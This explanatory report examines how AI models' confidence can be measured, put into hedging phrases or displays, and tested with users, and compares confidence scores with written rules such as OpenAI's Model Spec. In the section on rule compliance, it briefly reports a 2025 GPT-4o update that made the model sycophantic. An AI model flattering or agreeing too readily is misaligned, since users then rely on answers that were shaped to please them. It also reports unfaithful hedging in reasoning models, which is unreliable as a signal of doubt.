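The end score's exact calibration error is also uncertain. For 500 questions that the trained model answered with 27.4% accuracy, the paper reports an ECE of 0.036 in one place and 0.133 in another. Both are far lower than the untrained model's, but 0.133 is close to the error of 0.15 in the example above.

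An assistant could use both signals, starting a search when the marker appears during its reasoning and using the score to decide how to word the answer. The experiments covered only factual questions, and Guo and colleagues expect that programming and longer tasks may need several kinds of marker.

### From numbers to words

When the policy calls for a hedge, the assistant needs a phrase that readers will take to mean roughly the same as the score. It could print the number, but OpenAI prefers words to percentages, for reasons a later section covers.

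For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected ratings of how confident different wordings sound. They gave GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 questions with their answers and asked for ten wordings at each of five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. Five people rated each of the 10,000 wordings from 0 to 100. They used the most careful raters to set an acceptable range for each level and discarded ratings outside it. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 wordings with at least three remaining ratings each.

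They also trained a mapper, a small language model that reads a sentence and predicts how confident people would think it sounds. Its typical error on the test wordings was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked for a rating. The mapper may be more accurate partly because it was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings. It takes about a second to score the answers to a whole benchmark, while GPT-5 takes about ten minutes.

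A mapper this fast can carry out the last step of the message policy, checking the wording against the score. Suppose the assistant's score for a television station's name is 0.55 and it has written "It was most likely this station". If the mapper rates that sentence at 0.75, the system can ask for weaker wording before the user sees it.

The filtering also hides how much readers disagree. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as 30% or 70% confidence. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 30% and half take it to mean 70%, the average is 50%, even though no reader interpreted it that way.

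*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents each certainty phrase by a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number. "Maybe" could have the density $6x(1-x)$, which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. About 30% of interpretations would then fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 8% would be above 0.83. Developers can use these distributions to avoid phrases that many readers would take as an unhedged answer.

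Wang, Lam and colleagues also use the distributions to correct a speaker's choice of phrases. They compare the phrases with the outcomes and calculate how much each replacement would change the calibration error. An algorithm then finds the set of replacements that improves calibration most without changing the mix of phrases too much. The result is an instruction such as "change 30% of the uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

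They applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, treating the more detailed CT scan as the truth. Calibration varied widely between radiologists and between conditions. The radiologists tended to understate the chance of a condition when they thought it unlikely and overstate it when they thought it likely.

Replacing phrases this way recalibrates the wording, so it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant with a separate confidence score can help them do that by changing the phrase for its lowest-scoring answers.

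### What a model's own hedges mean

Many assistants already hedge without a separate score, so a builder might read the model's confidence from its wording. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether a model's hedges mean the same thing as a person's. They used earlier psychological studies to compile the average probability that people assign to each of 115 phrases. They then fitted a second set of values that best predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-4o was right when it used each phrase. The table shows some of the results for science questions.

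| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By these values, GPT-4o is more likely to be right when it says "I think" than when it says "very likely". The individual values are probably unreliable. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that such answers are never right, and several unrelated phrases have exactly the same fitted value, which suggests that the model rarely used some of them. The general finding that fitted values work better than human ones is more convincing. On school mathematics problems, the human values had an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o, which is worse than chance, and the fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

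A builder therefore needs one table for inferring a model's chance of being right from its wording, with values fitted to that model, and another for choosing phrases that users will understand, based on human ratings. The second table applies whichever model wrote the answer.

A fitted table is useful only if the model uses each phrase consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. The researchers measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of new samples that did not contradict it. For each model and dataset, the confidence that "I think" stands for is the average confidence of all the sentences containing it.

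Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers used averages from one dataset on another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For many models, moving to a new kind of question adds enough error to change the assistant's action when a score is near a threshold.

The phrases also differed little in the confidence they stood for. Most models ranked them in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

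Newer and larger models were generally more consistent, but not better at distinguishing the phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets, but its phrases all stood for almost the same level of confidence. MetaFaith, a prompting method covered in a later section, made the phrases even harder to distinguish in the four models tested with it.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

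Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "let me double-check", which can look like a sign of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such wording matches the model's internal confidence. A language model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded. The researchers compared these ratings with three measures of the reasoning model's confidence, based on its activations, its token probabilities, and how often ten new continuations agreed with the step.

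Comparing two ordinary assistant models with versions fine-tuned on long worked solutions isolates the effect of reasoning training. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence measured from the model's activations. Faithfulness is 1 when the model's wording matches its confidence at every step.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness | Median length in tokens |
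|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 8,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 7,300 |

The training made both models sound much less sure, while their internal confidence rose slightly. They had apparently learned the hesitant style of the worked solutions without learning when to hesitate. Prompts that make ordinary models' wording better match their internal confidence had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

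The size of the mismatch depends on how internal confidence is measured. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from new continuations. The correlation with token probabilities may be higher partly because they depend on the wording itself. A builder who reports a single faithfulness figure should also report which measure of confidence it uses.

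An assistant also should not hedge merely because its reasoning sounded unsure. "Let me double-check" may be a useful step towards a right answer, which the assistant can then state plainly. The marker that Guo and colleagues trained is a safer signal, because its reward depended on whether the answer was right.

### Who should write the hedge

A builder can let the model express its own doubt or have the system choose the wording. The first option needs less engineering, but how well it works depends on the model. Tao and colleagues used their mapper to turn models' answers to short factual questions into scores, counting a refusal as a confidence of 0. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure lowered the ECE of its wording from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 for its stated numbers. The same instruction raised the AUROC of GPT-5's wording only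 from 0.50 to 0.53, well below the 0.72 for its stated numbers.

Fine-tuning can help a model that hedges badly. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-8B, measured how much the answers to each question differed in meaning, and trained the model on sentences that expressed the corresponding level of doubt. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of the confidence expressed in its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the harder questions of SimpleQA, the ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so its wording was still far too confident.

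Having the system choose the wording is an older idea. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early chatbot in which a separate network chose which expression of doubt to include in the reply. With this design, the same score always produces an equally strong hedge, and a reviewer can inspect the rule. A builder can also recalibrate the scores or change the thresholds without retraining the model.

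Inserting a fixed phrase such as "I think" at the start of a paragraph also casts doubt on every claim in it, even if only a date is uncertain. The model may have hedged already, too. Duan, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to average several probability phrases in one statement. By the human ratings in their table, adding "I think" to an answer that already contains "almost certain" would lower the confidence readers infer to about 0.78, which may be far from the score. The system would have to remove the model's own hedges before inserting the phrase.

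One compromise is to have the system choose the level of confidence and the model write the sentence. Tao and colleagues' dataset suggests that models can do this fairly well. They trained another version of the mapper using only the levels the models had been aiming for, and its predictions were typically within about 9 points of the human ratings. The filtering probably makes this match look closer than it is, since it removed ratings far from those typical for each level.

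Three or four levels are probably enough, because most models barely distinguish one hedge from another and readers disagree about what hedges mean. The system can give the model the level for each doubtful claim, then use the mapper to check the finished sentences.

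## What users do when they are shown confidence

The hedging threshold in the last section depended on how many users catch an error because of the hedge, a quantity for which the examples used invented numbers. Experiments with users can provide real numbers, as long as they measure four outcomes separately. Trust is how reliable people say an assistant or an answer is. Agreement is how often their final answer matches the assistant's, which is desirable only when the assistant is right. Checking is whether they open a source or search before deciding, and accuracy is how often their final decision is right.

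Accuracy matters most, and the other three can change without affecting it. For example, a user may distrust an answer, search the web and still pick the wrong option.

### What people infer from ordinary answers

Most assistants show no score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to answer 40 questions each by estimating the chance that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded a score based on each model's token probabilities but did not show it to the participants.

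When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. The models' own confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the scores contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found something similar with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation then raised their confidence but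 not their accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues next simulated an assistant whose wording matches its confidence score. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as a low-scoring answer with a tentatively worded explanation. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The participants could recognize doubtful answers but knew too little to improve on them, which suggests that a hedge helps users much less when they can't check the answer.

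### Hedges in the assistant's wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in half the responses. Another group saw an impersonal hedge instead, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

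People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence here that hedges can improve decisions, but the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They could still help because the system was wrong half the time, so any extra caution was likely to lead to better decisions.

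The result may not carry over to a more accurate assistant. Suppose, as an invented example, that random hedges make people look up 20 answers they would otherwise have accepted, and that looking up gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the assistant is right half the time, the number of right answers among the 20 rises from 10 to 14. If it is right 90% of the time, the number falls from 18 to 14. An assistant that is usually right therefore needs hedges that identify its errors. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide that draws on this experiment, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends that builders test them with their own users.

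Whether people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that introduces it. Among the many phrases it tested, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 4% of people would rely on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% by "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% by "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% by "I'm completely sure it's". The listed figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "completely sure" could not.

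People also read hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

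The researchers estimated how often a confidently worded answer from GPT-4o would be both wrong and believed. They multiplied the share of its confidently worded answers that were wrong by the share of people who relied on confident wording.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confidently worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
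| Wrong and believed | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this protected users less than one might expect, because the same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. The model's errors also matter. If people had relied on confident wording in Japanese only as often as in English, the last figure for Japanese would still be 9.9%.

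Multiplying the error rates by the reliance rates gives only rough estimates, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. The estimates also assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Even so, a builder who has tested hedges only on English speakers can't assume that those hedges work the same way in other languages.

### Labels, percentages and sources

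An assistant can also show its confidence outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied such displays with interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

In an interview study, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

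Users act differently depending on how they interpret a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, about one in seven answers scored 85% is wrong, which is a good reason to check a medicine dose. Someone who reads 85% as "already checked" would skip that step.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% checked its answers some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources it gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways to check. Yet 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and games.

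In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

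People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains, excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Type of display | accuracy | 0.2% |
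| Type of display | trust, before learning the result | 0.3% |
| High or low confidence | accuracy | 0.7% |
| Right or wrong answer | trust, after learning the result | 48.5% |

Users' trust was slightly higher with confidence labels (by 0.13 standard deviations) and source icons (by 0.16) than with percentages. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two displays after correction for multiple comparisons.

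High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. If people had converted 85% and 30% directly to the five-point scale, the ratings would have been 2.2 points apart. Only one of the displays used percentages, but the effect of confidence level did not differ significantly between displays.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions differed by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale depending on the AI's certainty. People in both this experiment and the previous one noticed the AI's confidence but adjusted their ratings only slightly, by about 4% of the scale's range. The results seem to conflict because the AI's certainty explained 12% of the variation in people's confidence in this experiment, but the ratings moved by a similar amount in both.

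After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected trust. This is weak evidence against confidence displays, because a score adds little once people know the result. But it does suggest that a display won't protect an assistant's reputation when its answers are wrong. Trust also fell slightly more on average after a high-confidence display (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be safer.

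They also suggest that confidence displays work less well for medical questions. People trusted medical answers less overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

The study has two larger limits. Wrong answers came with high confidence as well as low, so the displays could not help anyone find the errors. Participants also made no decisions and had nothing to click, so the study measured only first impressions. It can't show whether an accurate confidence score would lead to more checking or better decisions.

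### Marking doubtful words and steps

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured users' decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web before choosing yes or no.

The first group saw no uncertainty display. The second saw a bar showing one score for the whole response. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw the response with its doubtful words shaded red.

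| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the response | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading words was meant as a warning, but it raised users' agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A builder who tracked only agreement with right answers would have judged the display a success.

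When people saw scores for individual steps, they agreed with the assistant about as often as when they saw no display, but they checked its answers less. They clicked a link for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people relied on the diagram instead of checking. Both the diagram and the single score for the whole response made people less confident in their own answers.

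None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. However, the researchers planned the sample to detect a doubling of the odds of being correct, a rise in accuracy from about 66% to 79%. The study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement of five percentage points.

The researchers did not calibrate the scores or choose responses with accurate scores, because they wanted to show people what current systems produce. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would use accurate scores. The displays also used token probabilities to score words but stated confidence to score steps and whole responses. The level of detail may therefore not explain all the differences between the displays' results.

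### Changing the calibration itself

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues varied the quality of the scores. They used ordinary classifiers, not language models, to predict rain and loan repayment. In the rain task, 150 people rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the prediction.

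Some participants saw the classifier's original probabilities and others saw recalibrated ones. Others saw probabilities that the researchers had also adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky decisions. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A stated probability $p$ has the effect of

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

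With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value that earlier research had fitted to Americans, a stated 90% has the effect of 79%, and a stated 10% has the effect of 17%. The correction reverses this, so the system displays 90% to convey a probability of 79%.

Recalibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the displayed probabilities. Adding the correction to the recalibrated scores significantly increased the correlation between decisions and displayed probabilities in both tasks. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the original, recalibrated and corrected scores, so a builder who measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

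The original scores were already fairly good, which makes the recalibration result less discouraging. Their ECE was 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, and recalibration lowered both to below 0.01. Many of the language models described earlier had an ECE several times higher, so correcting their scores could matter more. The correlation also measures only how closely people followed the scores, and following them more closely doesn't guarantee better decisions.

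The correction also makes the assistant overconfident by the usual standard. If it displays 90% for answers that are right 79% of the time, it would mislead users who take the number literally. If a builder uses the correction at all, it should change only the displayed number, and the message policy should still choose actions using the original calibrated score.

### Poor use of scores or poor scores

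One explanation for these modest results is that users ignore or misread confidence. The interviews by Warren and colleagues support this, as does a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 100 people visual puzzles on which the AI's answer was right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's probability for each option were right 60.5% of the time, which was not significantly more often than people who saw only its answer.

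The researchers then applied a simple rule to the responses of people who had seen the probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer if the AI's top option was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This raised accuracy to 69.5%, so the probabilities contained useful information that people had not fully used.

| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
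|---|---|---|
| People who saw the probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| The rule | 95.0% | 31.2% |

The whole gain came from accepting more right answers, since the rule corrected slightly fewer errors than people did on their own. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers applied the rule afterwards to the responses of only 20 people. In a third experiment, on logic questions from the American law school admission test, showing probabilities did not help either. Explanations written by a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone, perhaps because people could check the arguments themselves.

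The other explanation is that people have mostly seen poor scores. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so no user could have made good use of them. Warren and colleagues put high confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones, and Villavicencio and colleagues used scores of unknown quality. But when Steyvers and colleagues selected wording that matched real scores, people's beliefs became more accurate.

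These experiments probably found so little benefit mainly because most of them never gave people a good score to use. But the puzzle experiment suggests that better scores alone would not be enough. People also need to know what the number means and have some way to check the answer.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving all participants the same answers and a search tool. One group would see real, calibrated scores, a second would see the same scores shuffled among the answers, and a third would see no scores. The real scores should have an AUROC of about 0.8, within the range Yona and colleagues found in published results. The assistant should also be right about as often as it is in real use, instead of half the time.

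Half of the people in each group that sees scores would first learn what the scores are meant to mean and practise on questions with feedback. If people ignore scores, real and shuffled scores should lead to equally accurate decisions, even after practice. If people misread scores, real scores should help mainly those who practised. If poor scores were the main problem, real scores should help even without practice. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% would take about 1,400 independent answers in each group being compared, and more if each person gives several answers, because those answers are related.

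A builder could use the same experiment to choose the score below which the assistant hedges, because it would show how many more errors people catch with real scores, how many right answers they abandon, and how much time they spend checking.

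## Testing confidence scores against written rules

A builder who has trained a confidence score and chosen thresholds for it still has to show that it works better than written instructions, which take almost no effort to write and which anyone can read. Some kinds of instructions depend on the model's judgement of its own doubt as heavily as a confidence score does.

### The rules in use

The most detailed public example is the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, the assistant should voice doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should consider both how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, from mild embarrassment to serious injury. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

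1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking doesn't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before an assistant should give it without hedging. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. Hedging then scores higher on average than answering plainly when the chance of being right is below 0.88. If the outcomes are instead worth 1, 0.6, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, the ranking is the same, but hedging scores higher only when that chance is below 0.33.

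By default, the assistant should express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. OpenAI wants the doubt to sound natural. The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest a better reason, since people interpreted the same percentage quite differently. Microsoft's design guide, however, includes "I am 60% confident that" among its example phrases.

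OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). The latest version, which OpenAI announced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The same update removed much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Anyone who tests an assistant against the Spec should still copy the wording from the current version.

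In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character.

Other rules are much simpler, such as those that call for caution on medicine, law or money. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 Spec made providing information without giving regulated advice a developer-level rule, but made expressing uncertainty only a guideline. Users cannot override developer-level rules, but even hints in the conversation can override a guideline. The Spec therefore gave the rule about caution on certain topics more authority than the rule about expressing doubt in a particular answer.

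A knowledge-cutoff notice gives users the date when the model's training data ended. A standing disclaimer is the same warning attached to every answer or shown permanently under the chat box.

### Rules that assume self-knowledge

To apply topic rules, cutoff notices and disclaimers, the system only has to recognize a medical question or compare two dates. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right. But the instruction "Express uncertainty when you are unsure" works only if the model can make that estimate.

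A pair of examples in the 2025 Spec shows the difference. In both, a user asks for a word's MD5 hash, a 32-character code that a program computes from the text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorized it and can give it. But the hash of "gremlin" isn't widely published in this way, so the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the assistant hedges. A rule based on topic can't separate these two questions, since both are about hashes.

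The Spec's uncertainty rule is therefore close to the message policy described earlier, but without the numbers. The "degree of uncertainty" corresponds to the probability in the threshold formula, and the "impact of incorrect information" corresponds to the harm. The model has to estimate both, and a reviewer cannot inspect the values it used. A confidence score would let the reviewer see the probability.

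In another example in the Spec, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the assistant should search the web instead of repeating the 2022 census figure. A model could be very sure of that figure because it saw it many times in training, and ten sampled answers might all agree. A confidence score might therefore fail to flag the figure as outdated, whereas a rule to look up anything that changes over time would prevent the error without requiring the model to assess its own knowledge.

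These examples are easy to grade because the right behaviour is obvious. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version are also too obvious and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for hedging would be an answer with an 80% chance of being right and moderate stakes. An explicit threshold would help more there than another easy example.

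In its constitution, Anthropic raises a different objection to topic rules. It worries that if Claude learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, Claude may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. This objection is about how training generalizes, so it applies less to a rule that separate software enforces after the model has answered.

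### How well models follow written rules

OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), contrary to the Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five grades and counted 6 and 7 as compliant.

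| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the improvement is expected, because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The model with the highest score was also the grader, and it may have given higher scores to responses like its own.

The results provide little evidence about hedging in particular, because there are fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec. Even with three, a model that follows a rule 80% of the time would pass all of them about half the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often similar ones occur in real use.

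If every test of the uncertainty rule calls for a hedge, an assistant that always hedges will pass them all. A fair test must also count unnecessary hedges as faults, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva do when they measure faithfulness.

Developers adjust the amount of hedging in response to complaints. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. Removing caveats improves right answers but makes wrong ones more misleading, and the release note gives no figures on which happened more often.

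General instructions to express uncertainty don't help much either. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' hedges matched the models' own measured uncertainty across a wide range of models and tasks. Standard prompts improved the match only slightly, and some methods designed to calibrate models against the facts made it worse.

The MetaFaith prompts draw on research into metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking. They improved faithfulness by up to 61%. A 61% gain would take a model from 0.5, the score for always sounding certain, to about 0.8. Human judges preferred the new responses to the originals 83% of the time.

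This is good evidence that the content of an instruction matters. But 61% is the best case, and even faithful hedges don't flag errors that a model makes with high confidence. Such prompts also had almost no effect on the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested.

The effect of an instruction also varies between models, as it did between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in tests by Tao and colleagues. A builder who switches models can therefore get very different behaviour from the same rule.

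Standing disclaimers avoid this problem because they are always the same, but for that reason users can't learn from them which answers to doubt. Like the random hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, they might still help users of a very unreliable assistant.

Medical disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found them in 26% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. The study did not measure whether the disclaimers helped users make better decisions.

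### A comparison on 1,000 answers

None of these studies compares a rule with a confidence score on the same answers. A hypothetical example shows what such a comparison would involve.

An assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 200 are wrong. The wrong answers are 75 of the 300 medical answers and 125 of the 700 others. The assistant may hedge 300 answers. The written rule hedges the medical answers, while the score-based policy hedges the 300 answers with the lowest confidence scores.

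| Confidence score | Medical answers | Wrong | Other answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 26 | 13 | 74 | 37 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 36 | 110 | 44 |
| 0.80 | 110 | 22 | 120 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 74 | 4 | 396 | 20 |

The scores are calibrated, apart from rounding. Their AUROC is about 0.78, near the middle of the range Yona and colleagues found in published results, so the comparison doesn't depend on unusually good scores.

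The rule catches 75 errors, only slightly more than the 60 that hedging at random would catch on average, because medical answers are wrong only a little more often than the others. The score catches 130 errors, 49 of them medical and 81 on other topics, and hedges 170 right answers, compared with the rule's 225.

The score catches 130 errors and the rule catches 75, but this comparison counts every error equally. Suppose a medical error does five times as much harm as any other error. The total harm is then 75 × 5 + 125 = 500 units. The errors caught by the rule account for 375 units, or 75%, and those caught by the score account for 49 × 5 + 81 = 326 units, or 65%, so the rule does better when errors are weighted by harm.

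The two methods cover the same amount of harm when a medical error is about 3.1 times as harmful as a non-medical one. At that ratio, the 26 extra medical errors that the rule catches would do as much harm as the 81 non-medical errors that it misses. A builder only needs to judge whether the ratio is clearly above or below three.

These percentages hold only if users heed the rule's hedges as often as the score's. But users may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every medical answer. If they heeded the rule's hedges 13% less often than the score's, the rule's advantage in this example would disappear.

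### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

A builder can combine confidence scores with written rules. The assistant can hedge answers that score below a threshold, and a rule can set a higher threshold for medical answers than for others.

The earlier threshold formula gives consistent thresholds for ordinary and medical answers. If the assistant hedges ordinary answers below 0.55, the benefit of hedging a wrong answer must be 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times the loss from hedging a right one. If wrong medical answers do five times as much harm, this ratio rises to about 6.1, and the medical threshold is 6.1/7.1, or about 0.86.

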